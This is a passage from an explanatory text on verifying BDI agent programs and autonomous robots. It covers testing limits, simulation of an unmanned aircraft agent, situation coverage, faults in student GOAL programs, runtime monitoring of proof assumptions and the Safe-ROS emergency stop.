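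Nobody can test every path through a large BDI program, and passing unit tests doesn't show that the whole program is correct. Testing can still find faults, including faults in the real interpreter and hardware that a proof about a model would miss. It can also estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use, if the tests resemble that use.

Winikoff and Cranefield consider making agents easier to test by giving them fewer plans or turning off failure handling, but either change would remove the flexibility and robustness that people use BDI agents for. They also compare an agent to a pilot or surgeon, whom examiners can certify without testing them in every situation that might arise. Where a mistake could have dire consequences, they recommend safeguards around the agent, such as a second check on its information or the equivalent of a co-pilot.

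## Simulating the agent in its environment

A simulator runs the real agent program in a model of the world that responds to the agent's actions. Unlike a unit test with stand-ins, it keeps track of the agent's situation from one action to the next. For example, an agent that has walked to the station is still there when it looks for its bicycle.

Simulation also differs from model checking. A simulated world contains distances, speeds and delays, which the environments used with the model checker AJPF usually leave out. However, a simulator follows only one run at a time, so a simulated flight can show how close two aircraft come, but not what would have happened if the sensor had reported a second later.

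### An unmanned aircraft in simulated airspace

Regulators who certify an ordinary aircraft can assume that a competent pilot will fly it. For an unmanned aircraft, the manufacturer also needs evidence about whatever replaces the pilot. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) tried to produce such evidence by combining model checking with simulation.

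A Gwendolen agent called the Executive controlled a simulated aircraft through eleven flight phases, from waiting at the departure airport to taxiing in at the destination. The Executive repeatedly polled seven subsystems, including the fuel sensor, air traffic control and a sensor that detects other aircraft. It sent its decisions to a flight control system, and flight simulation software calculated how the aircraft moved.

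For the model checking, the team wrote 23 properties. Some came from the British Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that the written rules leave out. The rule that two aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right became:

```
□ ( B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid) )
```

One formula requires that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it is in the emergency avoidance phase. The formula doesn't mention turning right, because the route planner determines that. The results therefore depend on the assumption that the sensors, planner and flight controls all work. The formula also represents two other rules about avoiding collisions.

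The team first flew the Executive in the simulator and then model checked it. Most properties held, but AJPF found that the Executive violated one, which required it to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. At the end of a mission, the Executive still held an old fuel reading because it requested a reading at three points in the program but deleted the answer at only two. With two different readings among its beliefs, it could have approved a route for which it didn't have enough fuel. After the team added one instruction, a second check took about two hours and found no error.

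This fault had not appeared in the simulated flights because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. A flight with a nearly empty tank might have exposed it. The model checker found the fault without anyone having to think of that flight, though someone still had to come up with the property to check, which comes from good programming practice and not from any rule of the air.

Rules that contain numbers were harder to check. One rule required the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from any other, but AJPF's usual environment does not represent distances. Webster and colleagues therefore recorded one encounter in the flight simulator and built a simplified copy for the model checker, with explicit positions, headings and speeds. In the encounter, an intruder approaches head-on, the sensor detects it at 20,000 feet, and the Executive starts an avoidance manoeuvre. In the copy, the Executive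 believes the separation is unsafe exactly when the modelled distance falls below 500 feet, so the checked property covers the modelled world as well as the agent's beliefs.

With everything fixed, the model checker had only one run to examine, and the team concede that this resembles a test. They then varied the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held for all 1,001 values, but the intruder still always came from straight ahead. Adding detail to a model can reduce what a check covers. If the sensor reports only whether an intruder is approaching, checking both values covers every case. But in a detailed model where no aircraft happens to approach head-on, the checker never examines the avoidance plans.

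### How far a model is from the world

In the model given to the model checker, the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet during the encounter, but in the flight simulator they came within 820 feet. The model let the aircraft change its heading instantly, while the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second. After the team added this turn rate to the model, the minimum distance fell to 929 feet, and the property still held for every sensor range. The team suggests that the remaining difference of 109 feet may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model still left out.

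Both versions of the copy made the manoeuvre look safer than it was in the simulator. The first version's error, 309 feet, was almost as large as the 320 feet by which the simulated aircraft cleared the limit. The study had no real aircraft, so the simulator's 820 feet can't be compared with a real flight. If the simulator were also wrong by 309 feet in the same direction, a real aircraft would clear the limit by 11 feet.

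Other differences between a simulator and the world are harder to express as a distance. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) cite a report of a car's autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A simulator could reveal this mistake only if its designers had included a suitable moon. They also note that industrial simulators often run on software made for games, which favours realistic appearance over an exact description of each situation that a monitor could check.

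### Agents that play the people around a robot

BDI agents can also help test other programs. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), the program under test is ordinary Python code for a robot that helps a person assemble a table. When the person asks for a table leg, the robot holds one out. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it.

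Random tests of such a robot rarely get far, because a person who speaks and moves at random seldom completes a handover. The researchers therefore modelled the person, the sensors and the robot's code as agents in Jason, and generated tests as follows:

1. A controlling agent gives the other agents a set of beliefs, for example that the person wants two legs and will get bored.
2. Jason runs the agents, and their plans produce a sequence of actions.
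3. The test generator extracts the person's part of the sequence and fills in exact times and positions.
4. The simulated person follows this script while the robot's real code responds, and monitors check the requirements.

The 38 possible beliefs can form about 275 billion sets. The researchers chose sets by hand, at random, and by reinforcement learning, in which a program learned from rewards which beliefs made the agents use more of their plans. The learning took about three hours. All three methods produced tests that reached the highest achievable code coverage.

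They differed more in how often they tested the central requirement, that the robot releases the leg to a person who is ready. Hand-picked beliefs triggered the monitor for this requirement in 91 of 138 tests, learned beliefs in 24 of 134 and random beliefs in 7 of 100. Tests that combined the person's actions at random, without BDI agents, triggered it in only one of 100. Learning the beliefs saved labour, but picking them with human knowledge of the task tested this requirement far more often.

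A second study, *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), compared tests generated by BDI agents with tests made from random actions and from a model checker's example runs. The BDI tests covered 92% of the code in the table task and 86% in a home-care task, at least as much as either alternative. The BDI models also took less time to write than those for the model checker, about six hours instead of ten and a half for the table task and three instead of five and a half for home care.

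This table gives the number of tests, out of 160 per method, in which the table robot violated a requirement:

| Requirement | Random actions | Model checker | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or discard the leg in time | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep the leg if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

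Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the BDI tests were the most effective at finding violations. Only these tests exposed violations of all four requirements, but this advantage depends on two tests in the third row. Random actions were much better at exposing the danger of crushed fingers, perhaps because a person who acts at random is more likely to have a hand in the wrong place. The simulated person in the BDI tests follows plans that a programmer wrote, and may behave more sensibly than some real people would.

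In the home-care task, the robot shared a flat with a small dog. When they collided, the robot fell over and couldn't get up, which spoiled the rest of the test. All three test-generation methods found this problem, using 50 tests each. They also found that nothing in the robot's code enforced its speed limit.

### Covering situations instead of code

The table task has 6,500 possible combinations of what the person does and how the robot responds. The researchers sorted them into 14 groups and counted how many each method reached. The BDI agents and the model checker reached all 14, while random actions missed three, including every case in which the robot completed a handover to someone who had asked for three or four legs.

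Such a count is a form of situation coverage, which measures how many of the circumstances an agent may face appear in its tests. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, explain the need for it with a courier robot that leaves an icy road to avoid a crash and tries to stop on what it takes to be grass. The grass is covered with snow, so the robot skids towards a group of children with a sledge. If its programmers never thought of snow, neither the code nor the requirements will address it, and tests could cover every line of code and every requirement without including snow.

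Macro coverage measures what the simulated world contains, while micro coverage measures what happens during the run. A parked car on the map counts towards macro coverage even if the robot never goes near it. Micro coverage requires the robot to overtake the car, which is harder to arrange in advance.

*Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) gives the example of 15 junction shapes and four kinds of road user, which make 60 cases. Adding three kinds of weather, by day and by night, would make 360. Any such list relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, throughout each case. If a car recognises red bicycles but not white ones, a single test with a red bicycle will wrongly suggest that it handles the whole case.

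Experiments so far give little evidence that situation coverage finds more faults than random situations do. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* found only a very slight advantage. Proma and Alexander planted three faults in a simulated car at a T-junction. One made the car brake for another vehicle only within 1.5 metres instead of 2.5. They expected such subtle faults to favour situation coverage, but random situations exposed them better. However, their study counted failures, so a random method could score well by repeating one dangerous situation. In two earlier trials they summarise, situation coverage reached more of the possible situations in the same computing time. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) has since applied situation coverage to a drone in a mine.

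### What runs without failures can show

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 simulated flights without a failure. If its chance of failing on each flight is *p*, and the flights are independent, it completes all 1,000 with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. For *p* = 0.3%, this is about 5%. The flights therefore rule out a failure rate above roughly 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. They don't show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would complete all the flights more than a third of the time.

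In general, *n* runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the probability of failure per run. The same calculation works for hours if the failure rate is constant. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, the agent must run for about 30,000 hours without a failure. A hundred simulators running in real time would take 12 or 13 days. For a limit of one failure in ten million hours, they would need 34 years, and the count would have to start again whenever a programmer changed the agent. Alexander and colleagues hold that testing alone can't support a claim of fewer than one dangerous software failure in 10,000 hours, although it can contribute to a stronger claim alongside other evidence.

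Faster simulators would shorten the wait, but the calculation would still hold only if the simulated flights were a fair sample of real ones. Suppose that one real flight in 500 runs low on fuel and the Executive with the fuel fault mishandles half of these. It would fail on one real flight in 1,000, but in a simulator that always supplied enough fuel, it could complete a million flights without this failure. Sifakis and Harel similarly object to treating a low risk per simulated mile as a near guarantee that a self-driving car is safe. They argue that simulated miles are not all equally useful, and that developers have to explain how these miles relate to real ones.

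Testers who want good situation coverage deliberately choose unusual situations such as snow and low fuel. This may reveal faults sooner, but the proportion of failed runs no longer estimates the failure rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, the testers would have to know how often each situation occurs in the real world.

### Simulating the whole system or verifying its decisions

Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to validate an entire autonomous system. In road traffic, the number of vehicles keeps changing, and their positions determine which ones can interact. Perception usually relies on neural networks, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* that developers can and should formally verify the decision-making agent.

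These claims are mostly about different things. Sifakis and Harel want to evaluate the vehicles, roads and pedestrians together, while Fisher, Dennis and Webster promise results only about the agent's choices and recommend simulation for the control layer beneath the agent. Sifakis and Harel also see a role for formal methods. They propose a monitor that checks every simulated run against temporal logic formulas, and they favour designs that combine machine learning with explicit models. If an explicit model makes the decisions, it is the kind of component that Fisher, Dennis and Webster would verify.

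The two sides do disagree about whether results about the parts can support a conclusion about the whole. Fisher, Dennis and Webster would derive properties of the larger system from the verified agent and explicit premises about its environment. Sifakis and Harel doubt that anyone can analyse a complex environment thoroughly enough at design time. The aircraft study somewhat supports this doubt. Its model of the world simplified turns by making them instant, and comparison with a more detailed simulation showed how much this mattered. But the simulated flights had missed the fuel fault, which was in the decision-maker.

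Fisher, Dennis and Webster also want to distinguish an agent that causes danger by accident from one that knowingly chooses it, which they suggest may be worse. A simulated collision doesn't show which kind of agent caused it unless the simulator also records the agent's beliefs, and even then only for that run. A model checker can establish that, for every input it considers, the agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe.

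Formal verification suited the Executive's decision to avoid an intruder because the agent only needed to know that the intruder was there. Sifakis and Harel describe a self-driving car that may have to update its model of the surroundings and reconsider its goals about ten times a second. If its choice between braking and swerving depends on the exact speeds and positions of three other vehicles, reducing those values to "safe" and "unsafe" leaves the difficult part of the decision to the software that assigns the labels, and verifying the agent's plans doesn't check that software.

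## Code review of agent programs and norms

In a code review, people read an agent program without running it and compare it with what the agent is supposed to do. Reviewers need no simulator and can start before the program is finished. They may also notice that a requirement is missing, which a model checker can't do.

In code review, a person reads the program, whereas static analysis uses a tool to report suspicious patterns in the source text. In debugging, a programmer traces something the agent did wrong back to its cause. As Jensen and colleagues point out, this only makes sense once somebody has observed an error. Winikoff (2014), in *Novice Programmers' Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs*, calls the mistake in the program a fault and the resulting misbehaviour a failure. A reviewer has no failure to start from, so she needs to know which faults are likely.

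### Faults to look for

Suppose a cleaning robot has these AgentSpeak plans:

```
+!clean_flat <- !clean(kitchen); !clean(hall).
+!clean(R) : dirty(R)     <- go_to(R); brush.
+!clean(R) : battery(low) <- go_to(dock).
```

The last two conditions overlap when the kitchen is dirty and the battery is low. In that case, an interpreter that takes the first applicable plan sends the robot to the kitchen, where it may run out of power. Swapping the two plans would save the battery, but the interpreter would then count the kitchen as cleaned once the robot had driven to the dock.

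The conditions also miss a case. If the kitchen is already clean and the battery is full, neither plan applies, so the goal of cleaning the kitchen fails. The plan for the whole flat then fails too, and the robot never reaches the hall, even if it is dirty.

A goal that the agent never drops can cause trouble far from the rule that adopted it. Here are two rules from a GOAL version of the robot:

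```
if goal(clean(R)), not(bel(locked(R))) then goTo(R).
if not(goal(clean(R))) then goTo(dock).
```

The second rule sends the robot to its dock when it has no rooms left to clean. If somebody locks the study before the robot has cleaned it, the robot keeps the goal of cleaning it and never goes back to the dock. Both rules look sensible, but the program is faulty because it has no rule that drops this goal.

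Programmers often write a plan for handling failure that simply tries again. In Jason, `-!dock` marks the failure of the goal of docking:

```
+!dock <- go_to(dock).
-!dock <- !dock.
```

If a toy blocks the way, the robot keeps trying until its battery is empty, and nobody gets a warning. For every plan that retries, a reviewer should check what makes it stop.

Winikoff gives a real example of a belief that the agent never updates. A student's agent had to collect coloured blocks from several rooms and deliver them in a given order. In simplified form, one of its rules read:

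```
if bel(in(R), pos(B, R), right_colour(B), hands_free)
    then adopt(at_block(B)).
```

If the agent is in a room with a block of the right colour and its hands are free, it adopts the goal of going to that block. The agent fetched block 44 from a room, delivered it and went back. No rule had deleted the block's old position, so the agent still believed that the block was in the room. It then tried endlessly to go to a block that no longer existed.

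The program already recorded which blocks were gone, so the simplest repair was to add `not(gone(B))` to the condition. Winikoff therefore classified the fault as a condition that was too weak. Deleting the old position when the agent picks up the block would also have worked, but the same mistake would then have looked like a missing action, so counts of fault types depend partly on the choice of repair.

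Norms need a similar reading. This SLEEC rule for a care robot lacks an exception:

```
when MedicineDue then OfferMedicine within 10 minutes
```

If a nurse has already given the patient her medicine, the robot will still offer a second dose. The rule needs an "unless" clause, but the rule checkers described earlier would reveal this only if somebody had listed a double dose as a harm. A reviewer who knows how the ward works might spot the omission straight away.

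A deadline can also be impossible to observe. Under this obligation in the style of InstAL, the robot must offer the medicine before the patient falls asleep:

```
obl(offerMedicine, userAsleep, missedDose)
```

Suppose a norm requires a robot to give a patient medicine before the patient falls asleep. If no sensor reports that the patient has fallen asleep, the system never registers the deadline, and the robot can fail to give the medicine every night without the system recording a violation. To find this fault, the reviewer has to compare the norm with the list of events the robot can detect.

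### The mistakes of 36 students

Winikoff studied 55 GOAL programs that first-year students at Delft University of Technology had written for the block-collecting task. Four did not run. He tested the other 51 in more than 7,300 situations, including every arrangement of blocks within set limits, and only ten delivered the required blocks every time. He repaired the faulty programs with as few changes as possible and treated each difference between the original and the repaired version as a fault. He left out five programs that needed more than ten changes, because there were too many ways to repair them.

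The remaining 36 are the student programs that Savarimuthu and Winikoff used to judge their mutation operators. The table shows how many of them contained each of the more common faults. A program can appear in more than one row.

| Fault | Programs |
|---|---|
| Rules in the wrong order | 19 |
| Condition too weak | 15 |
| Two actions in the environment in one rule | 9 |
| Action missing from a rule | 8 |
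| Condition too strong | 7 |
| Wrong description of what an action needs or does | 6 |
| Rule missing | 5 |
| Condition wrong in another way | 5 |

The conditions and order of rules are closely related, because order matters only when the conditions of two rules hold at once. In 31 of the 36 programs, at least one fault concerned a condition or the order of the rules, and 14 programs had no other kind of fault. Only two programs contained typos, and one of those, `>` instead of `>=`, may have been a mistake in reasoning. By far the most common failure in Winikoff's classification was choosing the wrong action, which occurred in 29 programs.

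This gives reviewers a good idea of where to look, at least in programs like these. The students were beginners, all worked on the same simple single-agent task, and they had already removed the faults they could find themselves. Winikoff expects the importance of conditions and rule order to carry over to other agent languages, but he didn't test this. He found the faults by running and repairing the programs, which he calls very time-consuming. The study therefore doesn't show how many of them a reviewer would find by reading the code.

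The faults also changed as programs grew. Koeman (2019), in *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents*, ran tests on the work of student pairs at three stages of a similar assignment:

| | First | Second | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who handed in a program | 29 | 64 | 94 |
| Rules per program | 18.2 | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| Failures in handling perceptions | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Failures in handling goals | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
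| Failures in choosing actions | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The figures for rules and failures are averages. A rule for perceptions often turns one sensor report into one belief, so a programmer can check it almost in isolation. Choosing the right goal or action depends on many rules together, and failures to do so became more common. The comparison is rough because the first two stages were voluntary, so each column covers a different group of students.

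### Manual inspection and automatic tests

Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2016), in *Automating Failure Detection in Cognitive Agent Programs*, compared automatic tests with Winikoff's manual work on 20 student programs. Their tests use two main kinds of condition. One requires that something never happens, such as the agent having goals to be at two blocks at once. The other requires that one situation eventually leads to another. For example, an agent that believes it is holding a block in the drop zone must eventually put the block down.

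Winikoff had found 82 failures in these programs. Koeman and colleagues reproduced all of them, though ten required manual inspection, and found 20 more, most of which concerned perceptions or duplicate goals. The automatic tests never paused an agent, so they missed the ten failures that occurred only when somebody paused the agent while its environment kept running, so that outdated and new perceptions reached it together.

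This study did not compare testing with code review, since the manual work consisted of inspecting records of the agents' runs, and the researchers already had Winikoff's list of repairs. They also claim that automated testing is more effective than code inspection, citing a general article on finding defects in software. But they count stepping through a running program in a debugger as code inspection, which differs from reading a program against its requirements. Elsewhere they describe testing and debugging as complementary because they find different failures.

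Writing the tests also involved reading the programs. One method is to copy a rule's condition into a test and check that the rule's action follows. This finds a rule that never runs because an earlier one always applies. It can't detect a mistake in the condition itself, because the test contains the same mistake, so somebody still has to compare the condition with the requirements.

About 77% of the failures that the tests detected pointed straight to the faulty line. In a second set of ten programs, which had to meet more requirements, only 13 of 53 detected failures did. The researchers could not explain the drop. When an agent chose the wrong action, the tests hardly ever pointed to the fault.

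Reading the code has one clear advantage over testing when several agents run at once: a reader can find a fault however rarely it causes a failure. Koeman found that failures in single-agent programs occurred on every run, but with three agents, reproducing all the known failures took 11 runs on average and as many as 300 in a few cases.

### Following a failure back to its cause

In *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (2017), Koeman and colleagues explain that when an agent fails to choose the right action, the cause is often far from the failure, both in the program and in time. The agent that looked for block 44 went wrong when it entered the room because it had not deleted the belief earlier, when it picked up the block.

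Running the agent again may not reproduce a fault, because the environment and the other agents may behave differently. Omniscient debugging records a run so that the programmer can step backwards through it. In ordinary languages such as Java, existing omniscient debuggers made programs between two and 300 times slower. An agent makes far fewer high-level decisions than a Java program makes small computations, so Koeman and colleagues record only the incoming events, the changes to beliefs and goals, and the lines of code responsible.

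In a test with four agents playing a fast computer game, the recording reduced the number of decision cycles by about 10% and took about five megabytes per agent per minute. Storing the agents' complete state each time reduced the number of cycles by about 90% and took nearly 400 megabytes.

With such a record, the programmer could ask when the agent first believed that block 44 was in the room, and see that nothing removed this belief after the agent picked up the block. A reviewer could use the record to learn how the rules interact. But it covers only one run, so she would still have to read the program to find out what might happen in others.

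### Are declarative programs easier to review?

The GOAL website describes the language as intuitive and based on common-sense notions. This claim has some support, since the student programs had a median length of 220 lines and each rule includes the condition under which it applies. If most faults are in the conditions, a reviewer can concentrate on those.

But a rule can also be easy to misread. Nine of Winikoff's 36 students wrote rules with two actions in the environment, such as going to a block and picking it up. In most agent languages, the agent would finish the first action before starting the second. GOAL officially allows only one such action per rule, but the interpreter accepted these rules and attempted both actions in the same cycle, so the agent tried to pick up the block before reaching it. A reviewer used to other agent languages could easily make the same mistake.

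The larger difficulty is that rules interact. A program with 30 rules, about the average in the final stage of Koeman's study, has 435 pairs of rules. A reviewer can read 30 rules in a few minutes but is unlikely to compare every pair. One student in the study called the debugger "an essential tool for figuring out when a rule is fired". If a program's writers need a tool for this, a reviewer who has only the text will probably find it even harder. Studies of ordinary programming languages similarly find that many beginners understand individual statements but have trouble combining them.

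Winikoff suggests that a tool could find rules with overlapping conditions and warn the programmer. This would be useful because a tool can compare all 435 pairs, though the programmer would still have to decide which overlaps are faults. For example, the maze robot's plan for turning round overlaps with all its other plans on purpose, because it is meant for cases where no other plan applies.

He also advises programmers to write conditions so that only one rule applies in any situation. For the cleaning robot, this would mean adding "and the battery is not low" to the plan for dirty rooms. A reviewer could then ignore the order of the plans. But if the programmer later adds a plan for rooms where a child is asleep, she has to add "and no child is asleep" to the others, and may forget one. The program becomes easier to review but loses some of the modularity that makes BDI programs flexible.

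Declarative programs make it easier to review what each rule means, but not necessarily to predict what the agent will do. In Winikoff's results, 19 of the 36 programs contained rules in the wrong order, which suggests that reviewers need most help with predicting the agent's behaviour.

### Reviewers who are not programmers

Lawyers, nurses and ethicists, unlike most programmers, can judge whether a norm is right, but only if they understand what the written rule requires. The eight people who tried SLEEC for Getir Yaman and colleagues found it easy to write rules in the language. That result is encouraging, but people can still misread a rule they find easy.

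The ticket norm could be used to test whether lawyers understand the rules, because its NPL and SLEEC versions treat some fare dodgers differently. The experimenter would describe a passenger who boards a train without a ticket four minutes after entering the platform, and ask a lawyer what the passenger owes under each version. A lawyer who gives the same answer for both has missed the difference, even if she finds the rules clear.

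The conflicts and gaps that experts overlooked in the nine projects of Feng and colleagues are often hard to spot by reading the rules. A conflict may depend on two events happening a few minutes apart, and a gap is a missing rule. Nobody counted the faults that the experts corrected before the tool ran, so these oversights don't show that the manual review was useless.

### Rules written or reviewed by a language model

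A language model can draft plans and norms or comment on those that people have written. The faults Winikoff counted in first-year students' programs were mostly in the conditions and the order of the rules, but a model may make different mistakes, so reviewers can't assume the same pattern. Researchers could still apply his method by running the generated programs in thousands of situations, repairing them with as few changes as possible and counting those changes.

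Asking a model to review its own rules is risky, because it may misread them the same way both times. If it takes two GOAL actions in one rule to mean "first go, then pick up", it may write the faulty rule and then approve it. Its comments can still draw attention to a suspicious rule, but they don't guarantee that it has considered every pair of conditions, as a tool that compares all pairs would. It makes more sense to have such a tool list the overlaps, then run the program on those cases and have someone who knows the task decide which action is right.

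## From a verified program to the running system

A robot that drives through a nuclear waste store needs more than a verified program. It also has an interpreter, a system for passing messages, sensors and motors, and people give it instructions. A result about the program applies to the robot only if certain assumptions about these other parts are true:

| Link | What the verified program assumes | What can support the assumption |
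|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formula expresses what people need | Review with stakeholders, checks for conflicts and gaps |
| Program | The robot runs the same program that somebody verified | Model checking of the program itself, generated code |
| Interpreter | Each step follows the language's semantics | Proof or tests against the semantics |
| Middleware | Messages arrive intact and in time | Models with clocks, tests with lost and late messages |
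| Sensors and actuators | Beliefs match the world and actions take effect | Measurements, simulation, trials, runtime monitors |
| Users | People give instructions and react to warnings as the designers expect | Trials with users, models of what users believe |

One false assumption can break the argument from the program to the robot, however good the proof is.

### The interpreter and the code that runs

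*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) defines correctness in a way that makes the interpreter's role clear:

```
φ(s)  and  ⟨P, s⟩ →* ⟨done, t⟩  under S     implies     ψ(s, t)
```

A proof that program P is correct shows that if P starts in a state s that satisfies φ and finishes in a state t by steps that the semantics S allows, then ψ holds for s and t. If the robot's interpreter doesn't follow S, the proof is about a language that the robot doesn't use. Such mismatches occur in practice. For example, the GOAL interpreter accepted students' rules that contained two actions, although the language officially forbids such rules.

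Proving an interpreter correct requires showing that the semantics allows every step it takes in any program. Running many small programs and comparing the results with the semantics takes less work. Winikoff and Cranefield did something similar when they compared JACK's runs with their predictions.

AJPF partly avoids the problem because it executes the interpreter together with the agent's code, which Luckcuck and colleagues point out is the same code the agent will run in operation. If an interpreter fault made the agent violate the property, the check could reveal it.

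Another approach uses the same decision-maker for verification and operation. Yang and Holvoet (2022), in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, propose this for decisions specified in a logic based on GOAL. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is middleware through which a robot's software components exchange messages. Before deployment, the decision-maker generates every state the agents can reach, and a model checker examines them. On the robot, it takes beliefs from the sensors, makes one decision at a time and checks the resulting state against the safety rules.

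Checking only one state avoids state explosion during operation, but it can miss problems that arise later. For example, a robot may enter a corridor too narrow to turn round in, and each step may be safe until it meets an obstacle and has no safe decision left. Yang and Holvoet had tried the verification part on two example programs, but had not finished the part for the robot or proved the decision-maker correct. *Model Checking of vGOAL* later reports experiments with a logistics system of three mobile robots. The vGOAL interpreter generates safe decisions if the specification is sound, so separate evidence is still needed that the specification is sound.

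### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A runtime monitor can check during operation whether an assumption still holds. Louise Dennis describes one for the cruise control agent in a later paper that is also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*. To shorten the model checking, her team assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once. They wrote these assumptions as a trace expression, which defines the sequences of events that may occur. Software uses this expression to generate both the artificial environment for AJPF and the monitor for the real environment.

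The team verified that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always later believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The assumptions reduced the check from 32 minutes and 4,906 states to eight minutes and 1,677 states.

The original program could override a driver who accelerated dangerously. When the team removed this safeguard, the program satisfied the property only under the assumptions. They then ran the modified program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, and the monitor correctly reported that an assumption had failed.

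The warning comes only after the failure, so the car also needs a safe way to respond. Dennis mentions recording the event, handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode, but doesn't discuss which is best. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) consider monitoring unsuitable for critical properties that must not be violated, even if the system would detect the violation.

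According to Costantini, monitoring a trace expression usually takes time proportional to the number of events, and the main obstacle to using runtime verification is the difficulty of specifying what to monitor. A monitor also depends on accurate inputs. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting `safe` and those reports form a permitted sequence, a monitor that sees only the reports will not raise an alarm.

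### Safe-ROS, a robot with a verified emergency stop

Nuclear and chemical plants often have separate safety functions that act when a dangerous condition arises. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies this idea to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Standard ROS packages normally control the robot. They use a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to locate the robot on a map, plan a route and send velocity commands. The packages use probabilistic methods that can occasionally produce unsafe movements, so a separate safety system can overrule their commands.

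The team implemented one safety requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The Gwendolen agent responsible for this has a single plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

The emergency stop works as follows:

1. A Java program finds the shortest distance in each lidar scan. If it is below 0.05 metres, the program gives the agent the belief `too_close`.
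2. The agent's plan sends a stop signal and records that the robot has stopped.
3. A Python program called the interceptor, which normally passes velocity commands from the control system to the motors, replaces them with zero.

Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to verify that whenever the agent believes `too_close`, it eventually believes `stopped`. They also modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and proved that it replaces every velocity command with zero while a stop request is in force and otherwise passes commands through unchanged.

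The team then tested the whole system. In a simulated waste store, the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its start. The safety agent intervened so often that the team adjusted the route planner, but the agent still had to intervene several times afterwards. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, the team moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, though the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

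The model checking result is weaker than it looks, because the plan itself adds the belief `stopped`. If the plan omitted `stop_moving`, the agent would still believe it had stopped, and the formula would still hold. A better formula would require the action itself, which AJPF's property language can express.

The printed part of the verification environment also supplies `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. If the complete environment never supplied `too_close` either, the formula would be true whatever the plan did, though the full code may supply it elsewhere. One could check by deleting the whole plan and seeing whether verification then fails.

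The Dafny proof covers a handwritten model, not the Python code. In the model, a stop request stays in force until another message cancels it. But Benjumea and colleagues write that the interceptor resumes normal driving when no new stop signals arrive. The model doesn't include this rule, so the proof doesn't show when the robot may start moving again.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. AJPF can't express time limits, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually". They did not verify the middleware or the operating system, and the control and safety systems share a computer and a lidar, although a final version should separate them. They also concede that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's current job. An agent would be more useful for complicated responses, such as returning to a door.

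### An argument for one claim

An assurance argument states a claim about the deployed system, the premises that claim depends on, and the evidence for each premise. According to Winikoff, the software engineer Daniel Jackson recommends stating such claims in real-world terms. For a radiotherapy machine, the claim should concern the dose that reaches the patient, not the dose the software calculates.

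For the inspection robot, a suitable claim is that it stops before it touches a stationary obstacle. The argument needs four premises:

1. *Perception*: whenever an obstacle is within 5 cm of the robot, the agent believes `too_close`. The evidence is the laboratory tests. This is the weakest premise.
2. *Decision*: whenever the agent believes `too_close`, it sends the stop signal. Model checking can establish this with a formula that mentions the action.
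3. *Communication*: the signal reaches the interceptor, which then sends zero velocity to the motors. The evidence is the Dafny proof about a model, and the laboratory tests.
4. *Braking*: the robot halts within the remaining 5 cm. The evidence is again the laboratory tests.

At half a metre per second, the robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. In that time, the lidar has to complete a scan, the signal has to pass through the software, and the motors have to brake. The Gwendolen interpreter may add a delay because, as Dennis and colleagues explain, it polls the sensors for changes at regular intervals. The team could strengthen the braking premise fairly easily by measuring the whole delay directly.

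The perception premise is harder to support because nobody can list every object the robot might meet. The software reduces the lidar's three-dimensional measurements to a flat scan, which may leave out a low cable or an overhanging pipe. The lidar also measures distance from its own position, so somebody has to make sure that the 0.05 metres in the code corresponds to 5 cm from the robot's edge. The control system and the safety system share the lidar, so both miss any obstacle it fails to detect.

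Suppose, for illustration, that perception fails in one encounter in 100, the decision in one in a million, communication in one in 10,000 and braking in one in 1,000. The probability that at least one of them fails is then at most about 1.1%. A perfect decision would not noticeably reduce this figure. Adding a second sensor that also misses one obstacle in 100, independently of the lidar, would reduce it to about 0.12%. However, the sensors' failures may not be independent, because both a lidar and a camera might miss a glass panel.

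### Making different kinds of evidence support each other

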